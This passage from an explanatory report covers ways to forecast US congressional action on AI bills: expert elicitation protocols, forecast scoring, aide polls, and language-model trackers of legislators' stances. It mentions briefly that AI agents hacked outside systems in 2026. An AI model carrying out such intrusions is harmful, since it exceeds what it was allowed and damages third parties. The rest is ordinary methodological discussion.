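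The experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures over the three rounds. They may have persuaded one another, or some may have been reacting to the news, since the study ran in January and February 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI. The study took place more than a year before the hacking incidents of 2026.

The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to Delphi. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, present it as a tool for ecologists who must make decisions without good data, for example about koala populations. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the procedure in detail. For the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it would go roughly like this:

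1. Each expert reads the background material and privately writes down the lowest plausible chance of passage, the highest, and a best estimate.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

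The IDEA protocol does not require experts to agree. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it on questions about natural resources and found that pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones. Discussion among the experts also helped by removing ambiguity from the questions. Experts on Congress would need that help, because one might count a bill as passed if senators added its text to a defence bill, while another might not.

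*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour IDEA workshop on a related question. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. Their average estimate was 34 percent, and their 90 percent ranges averaged 11 to 61 percent.

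The participants' final estimates stayed close to their first ones, which accounted for 90% of the variation in the final estimates (R² = 0.9). R² can miss a shift that the whole group shares, since it would be 1 even if everyone had cut their estimate by ten points. The participants may have had good reasons to keep their estimates about the same, or they may have been anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one has already seen or given. Making first estimates in private keeps experts from anchoring on other people's numbers, but they can still anchor on their own.

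Background data can also anchor experts' answers. Before the workshop, the organisers compiled 35 past American innovations and calculated how often the government had led them. It had led 23 percent of the earlier AI developments and 78 percent of the megaprojects. An expert who saw only one of those figures would probably have started from it. The organisers showed all five of their categories, which is a sensible remedy. A larger study could also give random halves of the panel different starting figures and measure how far their answers diverged.

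### Weights from questions with known answers

A plain average gives a careful expert and a careless one the same influence. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, instead weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts do not. For a study of Congress, these might include how many AI bills in an earlier Congress received a committee vote, or how many days a certain bill waited for a floor vote.

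For each seed question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a value with a 50 percent chance and a value with a 95 percent chance. These three values create four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. If pᵢ are these expected shares and sᵢ are the shares observed over N seed questions, the expert's calibration score is

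P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two, and Cooke's model can drop anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

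Suppose two aides answer ten seed questions. For Alice, one true answer falls in the lowest interval, four in the second, five in the third and none in the highest, which gives her a calibration score of 0.68. Ben gives much narrower ranges, and six of the ten true answers fall outside them, three at each end, so he scores 0.002. Even if Ben's information score is twice Alice's, she gets more than 99 percent of the weight. If Alice puts the bill's chance at 5 percent and Ben puts it at 40, the plain average is about 23 percent, but the weighted average is about 5.

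Ben is overconfident, as experts often are. Cooke's model limits the error that overconfident experts introduce. An organiser can also reduce their overconfidence by showing them their results on practice questions before they make their actual estimates.

However, the weights help only if experts who do well on the seed questions also tend to predict Congress well. An aide who knows how many bills died in committee in 2023 may have no special insight into how senators would react to an AI disaster. With only ten seed questions, a good expert will also sometimes get a low score by chance. Organisers can use such weights in the last step of IDEA, a combination that Hemming discusses in *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, and publish the plain average next to the weighted one so that readers can see how much the weights change the result.

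### Scoring and pooling forecasts

Once the outcome is known, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a bill a 10 percent chance scores 0.01 if it fails and 0.81 if it passes. Someone who says 50 percent every time always scores 0.25.

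If five experts put the chance of a bill passing at 2, 4, 5, 10 and 30 percent, the mean is about 10 percent and the median is 5. Another common method, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability, gives about 7 percent. The 30 percent estimate raises the mean more than it raises the other two figures, which is useful if that expert knows something the others don't and harmful if the expert is guessing.

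If the bill fails, the mean forecast has a Brier score of 0.010, while the five experts' scores average 0.021. The difference equals the variance of their five estimates and would be the same if the bill passed. A group's mean forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average. It can still score worse than the best member, here the expert who said 2 percent.

Most AI bills fail, which makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose one of 20 bills passes. A forecaster who gives every bill a 5 percent chance has an average score of 0.0475, and one who gives every bill no chance scores 0.05, almost the same. A forecaster with insight might give the successful bill 40 percent and each of the others 3 percent, for a score of 0.019. It therefore makes sense to compare forecasters with the base rate, the share of similar bills that pass, rather than with a coin toss. Only a few in every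 hundred bills introduced in Congress become law, though leaders fold the text of some others into larger packages.

Judging accuracy on rare events also requires many forecasts. A forecaster who gives each of 20 bills a 1 percent chance of passing and one who gives each a 5 percent chance will most likely get similar scores, even though the second expects five times as many laws. Researchers can gather evidence faster by also asking about intermediate steps, such as hearings and committee votes, which happen more often.

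### Passage in stages

Intermediate steps can also help experts make the estimate. If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce their bill in 2027, the experts could estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| The Senate Commerce Committee approves the bill | 0.3 |
| The full Senate passes it | 0.5 |
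| The House passes the same text | 0.6 |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 0.7 |

The chance that the bill becomes law is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percent.

Each later figure must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The House might have only a 20 percent chance of passing such a bill when nobody knows what the Senate will do, but a 60 percent chance after the Senate has passed it, because a bill with that much support has already overcome many objections. An expert who used 20 percent instead of 60 would get an overall probability of 2 percent. Small errors also compound. If each figure in the table were 0.1 lower, the product would be about 2 percent, and if each were 0.1 higher, it would be 13 percent.

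A list of stages may also omit a route to becoming law. Sponsors often try to attach their proposals to the annual defence bill, which 90 percent of the congressional aides in Punchbowl News' poll, The Canvass, thought Congress was likely to pass in its final weeks in late 2024. If the AI bill has a 6 percent chance of passing on its own and, if that fails, a 5 percent chance of becoming law as part of a larger package, its total chance is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05, or about 11 percent. Experts should therefore also estimate the total directly and explain any large difference from the product of the stage probabilities.

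The website 535.fyi's *Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026) used statistical models to apply this approach to a different AI bill in June 2026. The bill, which would promote exports of American AI, had cleared a House committee by 37 votes to 7. The site estimated a 7 percent chance that it would reach the House floor, a 99 percent chance that it would pass if it did, and a 17 percent chance that it would survive everything after that, which gives an overall chance of about 1 percent. A separate simulation of members' votes put the chance of passing on the floor at 96 percent, but the difference hardly matters because most of the doubt is about whether leaders would schedule a vote. A poll of members' support would have measured the least uncertain part of the process.

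### Given an incident, or because of one

Campaigners and companies often want to know how a serious AI incident would change a bill's prospects. An organiser can ask experts for the chance that Congress passes a testing law if such an incident happens in the next year, and the chance if none does. The difference between the two answers may not equal the effect of the incident.

Suppose AI progress has an even chance of being fast or slow. An incident has a 60 percent chance of happening if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow. Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing the law if progress is fast and 5 percent if it is slow, whether or not there is an incident, so the incident has no effect on passage. But a forecaster who reasons correctly will put the chance of passage at about 16 percent if there is an incident and 10 percent if there is not, because an incident is a sign of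 fast progress, and fast progress makes the law more likely.

The conditional forecasts are still useful for planning for a world in which an incident has happened. Estimating the incident's effect on the chance of passage requires a different question, such as how that chance would differ between two worlds that are identical until luck decides whether an attack by an AI agent succeeds. No outcome can settle this question, since only one of the two worlds will exist. Another option is to hold the suspected common cause, the pace of AI progress, fixed by asking for separate forecasts under fast and slow progress.

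The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asks for conditional forecasts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The institute treats such differences as partly identifying the extra risk from rapid progress. They don't identify it fully because a world with rapid progress may also differ in its politics, its wealth and the care its AI companies take.

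### What aides predicted in The Canvass

For years, Punchbowl News has asked congressional aides for informal forecasts. In September 2023, far more aides expected Congress to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority or pass a farm bill that year than expected it to regulate AI.

| Event | When asked | Aides who said "likely" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reauthorisation in 2023 | September 2023 | 82% | Passed in May 2024 |
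| More funding for Ukraine in 2023 | September 2023 | 73% | Passed in April 2024 |
| Farm bill in 2023 | September 2023 | 61% | Not passed |
| AI regulation in 2023 | September 2023 | 13% | Not passed |
| Government shutdown before January 2024 | September 2023 | 92% | No shutdown |
| Farm bill in 2024 | February 2024 | 48% | Not passed |
| AI regulation in 2024 | February 2024 | 14% | Not passed |
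| Government shutdown in 2025 | September 2025 | 79% | Began in October 2025 |

The aides were right about AI and reasonably good at judging which bills were most likely to pass, but they expected results too soon. Congress cleared the aviation bill on 15 May 2024, after what Bloomberg Law's *FAA Bill Delivers Lawmakers Hard-Fought Wins Before Election* (2024) called "months of tense debates". In November 2024, Law360's *Legislation Most Likely to Pass in Lame Duck Session* (2024) predicted that lawmakers would extend the old farm programmes for another year if they could not pass a new bill. The farm bill was still pending in April 2026, when 48 percent of aides again thought it likely to pass.

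The aides' accuracy depends on how one reads the question, which asked them to rate the chance that Congress would "pass legislation to address" each issue. Congress passed short extensions of the aviation and farm programmes in 2023, so aides who expected legislation were right if those extensions count. The shutdown question is less ambiguous. According to Punchbowl News (2023), Congress narrowly avoided a shutdown at the end of September, and about four in five lobbyists surveyed in October still expected one before the end of the year.

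The 13 percent for AI regulation is the share of aides who called it likely, not the probability that it will happen. Suppose 13 aides out of 100 put the chance of an AI law at 60 percent and the other 87 put it at 5 percent. The average estimate would be 12 percent. If the 87 put it at 40 percent instead, they would still not call the law likely, but the average would be 43 percent. If all 100 put the chance at 30 percent, the share calling the law likely would be 0 percent.

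The full breakdown of answers somewhat narrows the range of probabilities aides could have had in mind. In the February 2024 results from Punchbowl News, 1 percent of aides called AI regulation that year very likely, 12 percent somewhat likely, 12 percent neither likely nor unlikely, 31 percent somewhat unlikely and 43 percent very unlikely. If those phrases stand for 90, 65, 50, 30 and 5 percent, the average forecast is 26 percent. If they stand for 85, 60, 40, 10 and 1 percent, it is 17 percent. Asking aides for a numerical probability would remove this guesswork and take no longer.

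Specialists can make similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report of an early result after critics pointed out that one question had asked panel members to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress (recorded in the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*). The answers estimated the share of panel members who would choose each scenario, not the probability of that scenario.

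Comparisons over time also need care. Punchbowl News printed a series in which the share expecting AI regulation fell from 21 percent in July 2023 to 13 percent in October and 8 percent in November. The first two figures come from lobbyists and the last from congressional aides. The share also fell among aides alone, from 13 percent in September to 8 percent in November. But the question was about the current year, so Congress had less time left to act at each survey. When aides were surveyed with all of 2024 ahead, the share rose to 14 percent. Using a fixed period, such as the next twelve months, would have separated changes in the prospects for regulation from the effect of having less time left.

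In April 2026, Punchbowl News reported that 11 percent of congressional aides thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended about eight months later. The figure was 18 percent among Republican aides and 5 percent among Democratic aides. Republicans controlled both chambers, so their aides may have known more about their leaders' plans. They may also have expected what they hoped for, since overriding state AI laws was a Republican priority. A pollster with a record of each aide's earlier forecasts could start to distinguish better information from wishful thinking.

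### When a law counts

Public forecasting sites avoid some of these problems by asking for probabilities and publishing the results, but their forecasts of AI law in 2025 differed widely. The crowd's final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* was a 1 percent chance that a law regulating AI would take effect before 2026, and none did. The combined forecast of 25 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, which had the same deadline, was at one point 65 percent.

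The first group is not necessarily better at forecasting. Its 1 percent was the last forecast before the question closed, when much of the uncertainty may have gone, whereas the 65 percent was a snapshot. Researchers can compare such groups fairly by averaging each group's Brier score over the period when both were forecasting.

The two groups may also have had different laws in mind. In 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. As of December 2025, it was the only AI law that Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* listed as enacted. A forecaster could reasonably call it a federal bill on AI regulation, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative ruled it out in advance because it covers content, not AI systems or their development. The initiative counted only laws that mention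 AI explicitly, target it specifically and create binding requirements. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not qualify.

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open was similarly careful in defining a question about whether the Senate would approve a ban on state AI regulation. A ban of any length would count, even if it applied only to states taking federal money, but it had to be in a bill passed through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs just a simple majority. Without such rules, forecasters who agreed about what Congress would do could still give different probabilities because they interpreted the question differently.

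Tight criteria can also exclude an event that most people would think relevant. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. It also reported a new restriction on access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

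Congress passed no new law for any of this, so a forecast of legislation would have missed it. The panel's question about governments was not a forecast of what Congress would do. On Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, where people trade with play money, the price implied a 26 percent chance that a statute or order would impose a new AI safety requirement on a private company in 2026. The implied chance of a statute alone is therefore at most 26 percent. The market's outcome may depend on whether a June order from President Trump was binding. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AISN #75* that the order was "asking" companies to give the government new models 30 days before release. If companies could refuse, the order contained no requirement.

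### Who makes the forecast

A price or an average also depends on who takes part. A Manifold market on whether the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 would become law before 2027 showed a 37 percent chance, but only about two people had traded on it. That is far above the base rate for an ordinary bill. In a busy market, other traders would have an incentive to push the price down, though the incentive is weak for rare events because someone who bets against a bill priced at 5 percent must tie up 95 cents for months to earn 5 cents.

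In the workshop on government-led AI projects, the forecasters' average was 28 percent and the policy experts' was 40 percent. People who believe government will play a large part in AI may be more likely to become experts on AI policy. The experts may also know things the forecasters don't. An organiser can handle this difference by recruiting both groups, fixing the size of each in advance and publishing their averages separately. For a bill in Congress, the panel would also need people who know how the chambers work, such as former leadership aides, because knowing a lot about AI is little help in predicting a committee's schedule.

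AI systems are now an alternative to some of these people. The best ones forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on general questions. They are also cheap enough to run on every AI bill, estimating its chances at every stage and updating the estimates daily. This would produce the long record that rare events require.

But asking one model many times is not like asking many people. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance and the correlation between any two errors is r, the error variance of their average is

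r + (1 − r)/n

times that of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.8, which might be realistic for repeated runs of the same model, averaging ten forecasts removes only 18 percent of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten human experts removes 63 percent. Both correlations are invented, but they show why a mixed panel of people and different models may do better than a larger number of runs.

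A good record on general questions also does not guarantee good forecasts of AI bills, and tests on past bills are unreliable if a model had access to the outcomes. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 would allow a better test. Researchers could give AI systems, aides and professional forecasters the same list of bills and resolution criteria, lock in their forecasts before any committee votes, and score all three groups against the base rate when the Congress ends.

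## Scoring the public record: statements, signatures and votes

Researchers can directly score what legislators have said, signed and voted for, which is also where forecasters usually start when they estimate a bill's chances. Scoring this record requires nobody's cooperation, and anyone can check a score against the quotation or vote behind it. But the record contains only public positions, and it is much fuller for some legislators than for others.

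To score statements, a researcher collects what each legislator has said about AI, writes a rubric (the rules for turning statements into scores), applies it, checks the scores and reports how many legislators had said nothing that could be scored. Small choices in the rubric can change a legislator's score a great deal. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity deserves attention. He would score high on a rubric for concern about extinction but low on one for belief that extinction is likely.

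### One model to search, another to score

In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe published a study of every sitting member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored members from 0 to 100 on three scales: how seriously they took the prospect of human-level AI, how much they worried that AI could threaten humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. Repeating the study would cost about $300.

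Roe concluded that roughly 20 members took human-level AI seriously, and named 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Roe's plot of the scores against members' ideology showed no obvious party divide on human-level AI. The members who worried most about humanity were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus only on China. The ideology scores came from the website GovTrack, which calculates them from the bills members cosponsor, according to Ballotpedia's *GovTrack's Political Spectrum & Legislative Leadership ranking*.

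Roe checked many of the quotations against their sources and found few errors, but a genuine quotation can be weak evidence. Roe quoted Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, as predicting that AI would probably be among the most consequential technological changes of the century, which someone who expects AI to stay well below human ability could also say. For Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, the evidence was a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone.

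Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, or 28 percent of Congress, and Roe left them off the charts instead of giving them zeros. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara 2026), which uses language models to place Middle Eastern parties on political scales, explains that a party has no position on a question that doesn't apply to it. Entering a number anyway pulls every average towards a view that nobody holds. Roe's China scale still has a version of this problem, because a zero can mean either that a member never mentions China or that the member thinks China is irrelevant to AI policy.

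The 151 silent members also leave it uncertain what share of Congress takes human-level AI seriously. The share is about 4 percent if none of them do and 32 percent if all of them do.

### From 20 members to 162

Oz Amram's tracker, announced ten months later, built on Roe's study but did not repeat it. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously, which makes the change since Roe's study look huge.

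| | Roe, January 2026 | Amram, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Taking human-level AI seriously | Taking catastrophic risk seriously |
| Scale | 0 to 100, then a list of names | Letter grades, with A and B counted |
| Members | The Congress then sitting | The Congress that convenes in January 2027 |
| Sources | Web search | Claude's research, including posts on X |
| Human checks | Many quotations, some scores | Grades of nearly all senators, fewer in the House |
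| Result | Roughly 20 members | 162 members |

The two counts measure different things. Roe judged that seven of the 21 named members worried only or mainly about losing an AI race to China, so they might not qualify for an A or B from Amram. Conversely, a member who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pandemic could take catastrophic risk seriously without expecting human-level AI. The November elections also changed which members were being graded.

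Even with an identical rubric, a longer record produces more positive results. If each of a member's statements about AI has a chance q of containing a strong warning, the chance of finding at least one such warning in n statements is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that any one statement contains a strong warning, is 2 percent, a researcher has an 18 percent chance of finding a strong warning in 10 statements and an 87 percent chance in 100. Researchers find more statements when they search X as well as the web, and in years when AI is widely discussed in Washington. The number of statements may also help explain why Amram counted 42 percent of senators but only 28 percent of representatives, since senators tend to get more press coverage. House grades were checked less thoroughly, which could have raised or lowered the House figure.

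Some members probably became more worried during 2026, after AI agents hacked outside systems and AI company employees issued public warnings, but the two counts cannot show how many. To measure the change, a researcher could take the members who served throughout the year, date all their statements, and have the same scorer apply the same rubric to what each had said by January and by November. Scoring an equal number of statements from each period would keep members from scoring higher in November just because they had said more by then.

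DConAI, another recent tracker, comes closer to this by charting support over time. Amram writes that DConAI covers more topics but has probably had less human review, and he has proposed merging the two projects. A merged tracker would need to rescore old statements whenever the rubric or the model changed; otherwise, the change would appear on its charts as a shift in opinion.

### Asking members to approve their labels

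For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed" based on their statements and bills. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right, a check that neither Roe nor Amram used. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements.

Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were labeled positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party held the opposite view. These results are compatible with Roe's study, which found no party divide on human-level AI, because someone can take human-level AI seriously and also be positive about AI. A Republican who expects superintelligence and wants America to build it first does both. Mathur's evidence also included bills to preserve state AI laws and calls to loosen permit rules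 for AI infrastructure, so the labels partly reflect older party disputes about regulation and energy.

The emails changed the results. Press staff for Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur relabeled about a dozen members "mixed". Without those changes, the share of Democrats labeled "critical" would have been about nine percentage points higher. Only one Republican office asked for a new label, to make clear that its member was very positive.

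A member's office can correct a misreading of the member's views, but it also has an interest in how the member looks. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that the country could face "a revolution" if it did not prepare for AI. The statement he sent Mathur praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to its dangers. Either statement could be closer to his private opinion. Readers would learn more from a tracker that recorded both, with their dates and audiences, than from one that replaced the first with the second.

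### Would another coder give the same score?

Amram's review of Claude's grades for senators can catch mistakes, but a person who sees a grade before reading the quotations may be swayed by it. A better test is to have two people grade the same senators separately, without seeing Claude's grades, and compare all three sets.

As with aides and their members, the coders would sometimes agree by chance. The usual measure that corrects for this is Cohen's kappa,

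κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when few members qualify. If two coders each pick out 4 percent of Congress and agree on 95 percent of all members, kappa is only 0.35. Each coder would list about 21 names, but only eight names would be on both lists. For letter grades, a weighted version of kappa treats a disagreement between A and B as less serious than one between A and F.

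Chueri and Törnberg (2026) give an example of fuller testing in *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and used a keyword search to find 19,411 that might concern AI. The search was deliberately broad because later steps could not recover a speech it had missed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked out 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. The model was not given the speaker's party, so it could not use party stereotypes to fill gaps in a speech.

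On 538 speeches, the model and the lead human coder agreed with a kappa of 0.95. On another 190, chosen because they were difficult, the model and a second person agreed with a kappa of 0.68. The lower figure is more relevant to a count such as Amram's, which depends on the members who fall just above or below a B.

Human coders disagree too. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) describes a test in which two trained assistants judged whether tweets were relevant to content moderation. They agreed on 94 percent of the tweets in an older sample and 86 percent in a newer one. On the tweets where they agreed, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, gave the same answer 91 percent of the time in the older sample and 84 percent in the newer one. The model's accuracy on the other tweets is unknown, because there was no agreed answer to compare it with.

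Models can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Gara had nine models from eight laboratories rate parties and found high agreement (0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle missing ratings). Gara stresses that this shows only that the ratings are reproducible, since models trained on overlapping data may share a bias. Written definitions of each scale reduced the average gap between two raters from 2.8 to 2.5 points on a 21-point scale.

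### Ranks, levels and party comparisons

Language models may not be accurate enough to justify a score as precise as 60 out of 100. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) asked seven models how much Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues in their manifestos. The models correctly identified which of four parties emphasised an issue most 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for always naming the same party. But they placed a single party correctly on a four-level scale only 22 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for always giving the same answer.

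Those models worked from memory, whereas GPT-4o had Claude's research to read, so Roe's scores may be better. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 96 percent, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. Quotations are less direct evidence than stated levels, and Roe's China scale defined only 0, 50 and 100, so it is safer to read the scores as a rough ranking than to treat 60 as twice as much concern as 30.

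Mistakes in individual scores can also reverse a conclusion about a group. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science with many combinations of models and settings, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to wrong conclusions in 31 to 50 percent of cases, even with highly capable models. Newer models may do better, but a finding that Democrats worry more about extinction than Republicans should hold with a different prompt and a different model before anyone relies on it.

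Errors that differ by party are especially harmful to such comparisons. Gudiño-Rosero's tests of simulated lawmakers compared ratings built from past records with ratings of the same lawmakers' actual speeches, and the two matched less closely for the more conservative parties. One possible reason is that politicians on the left more often state the action they want, while those on the right more often describe a situation. A model might then classify a Democrat's call for AI testing as support but fail to detect a Republican's equally sincere alarm. Reporting kappa separately for each party would help reveal such errors.

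### Silence, audiences and old quotations

Legislators who have said nothing about AI may not care about it, or they may be staying silent because they are negotiating or because their voters and donors disagree with them. Many others with opinions will have had no occasion to express them, since only about 1.3 percent of the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected were even possibly about AI. Trackers should therefore classify silent legislators as "unknown". For example, the 58 senators outside Amram's 42 do not necessarily reject the danger.

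What legislators say in public depends partly on their audience. A senator may stress extinction to one audience and China to another, and sincerely hold both concerns. What they say also depends on whether their party is in government. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI's effects on work as an opportunity, even after adjusting for party type, country and year. A party that changes its tone when it enters government may therefore be responding to its new role rather than changing its beliefs.

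Strong statements also stay on the record after opinions change. In 2024, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats on a House task force backed 85 recommendations on AI. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of the bipartisanship later "ground to a halt". A tracker that still counted those endorsements at full strength would miss the change. If it counts everyone who has ever made a strong statement, its total can fall only when members leave Congress. It would help to show the date of each member's latest relevant statement and a separate score for the past twelve months.

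### Signatures on a shared text

Signed statements need less interpretation, because every signatory endorses the same words. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His signature is clear evidence that he expressed concern publicly, but the statement named no policy, so it does not show whether he would vote for licensing or a ban.

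The campaign group ControlAI asked members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a more specific statement, which supports binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 had signed by December 2025. Signing commits them to regulation by law, though they could still disagree about the details of a bill.

A count of signatures is weak evidence of what the members who didn't sign think. If a campaign collected 100 signatures after asking 150 parliamentarians, most would have agreed, but if it had asked all of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses, more than nine in ten would have declined or never answered. Ministers are also unlikely to sign a call for their own government to change its policy, even if they agree with the call. Campaigns could make their lists far more informative by publishing how many people they approached and how many refused.

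### Votes on state AI bills

A vote is a decision on a specific text, and it usually carries more political risk than a speech. Congress has voted on little AI legislation, so the best early evidence comes from the states. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final-passage roll calls between 2019 and 2022. Two coders independently sorted the bills by whether they protected consumers, for example from discrimination by algorithms, then met to settle unclear cases. Most of the bills that didn't protect consumers promoted economic development.

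For the consumer-protection bills, Parinandi and colleagues estimated that the chance of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for Democrats and 84 percent for Republicans. Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after accounting for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference, a contrast that an average over all AI bills would have hidden.

Parinandi and colleagues also report that AI votes became more partisan over the period, but their index of party conflict makes this harder to interpret. As printed in a footnote, the index takes the size of the gap between yes and no votes within each party, regardless of which side won, and halves the difference between the two gaps. A vote with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against would therefore score zero, the same as a unanimous vote. The comparison of yes votes by party is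 easier to trust.

These bills predate the current debate. The examples that Parinandi and colleagues describe range from rules on government use of facial recognition in Colorado to a partnership between universities and companies in Utah, and none resembles mandatory testing of advanced AI. The bills are better evidence of how AI can divide legislators along existing party lines than of how a state senator would vote on superintelligence.

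### How votes become ideology scores

The measure of ideology that Parinandi and colleagues used comes from an ideal-point model, which places legislators on a line according to how they vote. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes the standard version. Each legislator has a position x, and each bill has a polarity a, which captures how strongly it divides the two ends of the line, and a popularity b. In a common form of the model, the chance of a yes vote is

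1/(1 + e^−(ax + b)).

Suppose a liberal legislator is at −1 and a conservative at +1. If a bill has a polarity of −1.5 and a popularity of 1, the liberal has a 92 percent chance of voting yes and the conservative has a 38 percent chance. If the bill's popularity is 5 instead, the chances rise to almost 100 percent for the liberal and 97 percent for the conservative. A computer estimates the positions, polarities and popularities that best fit hundreds of recorded votes.

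Votes on very popular bills reveal little about any legislator's position. NOTUS cites AI measures that produced votes of 99 to 1 and 409 to 2. These votes show that Congress can agree on some AI questions, but a cautious supporter of regulation and an enthusiastic one could both have voted the same way.

NOMINATE, the best-known family of scores for Congress, uses a related method. Voteview's *Data* explains that the standard scores hold a member's position fixed. Voteview also publishes Nokken–Poole scores, which let the position change from one Congress to the next. Neither set of scores can show that a senator has changed position on AI alone, because votes on taxes, judges and spending make up most of the record. Models that adjust for particular issues need enough votes on each issue, and there are very few on advanced AI.

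Those few votes are also an unrepresentative sample. The National Conference of State Legislatures identified 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, and Parinandi and colleagues found only 32 final-passage votes. Bills that leaders bring to a final vote usually pass. *Semantic Scaling* (2024) cites the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, who argue that parties in Congress limit defections mainly by controlling which bills reach the floor.

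Suppose a majority party is united on half of its AI bills and split on the rest, and its leaders schedule votes only on the bills that unite it. Its members will vote together every time, and a researcher who looks only at roll calls will conclude that AI does not divide them. Researchers can correct part of this error by adding cosponsors and committee votes for bills that never reached the floor. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has cosponsors but no floor vote, so its record identifies a few supporters but does not show where most senators stand.

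## Why stated support may not become a vote

Suppose all 100 senators answer a poll, and 60 say they would vote for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The bill could still fail. Some of the 60 may not have given their real opinion. Others may sincerely support the bill but vote against it under pressure from their leaders, or change their minds before the vote.

### Answers that differ from opinions

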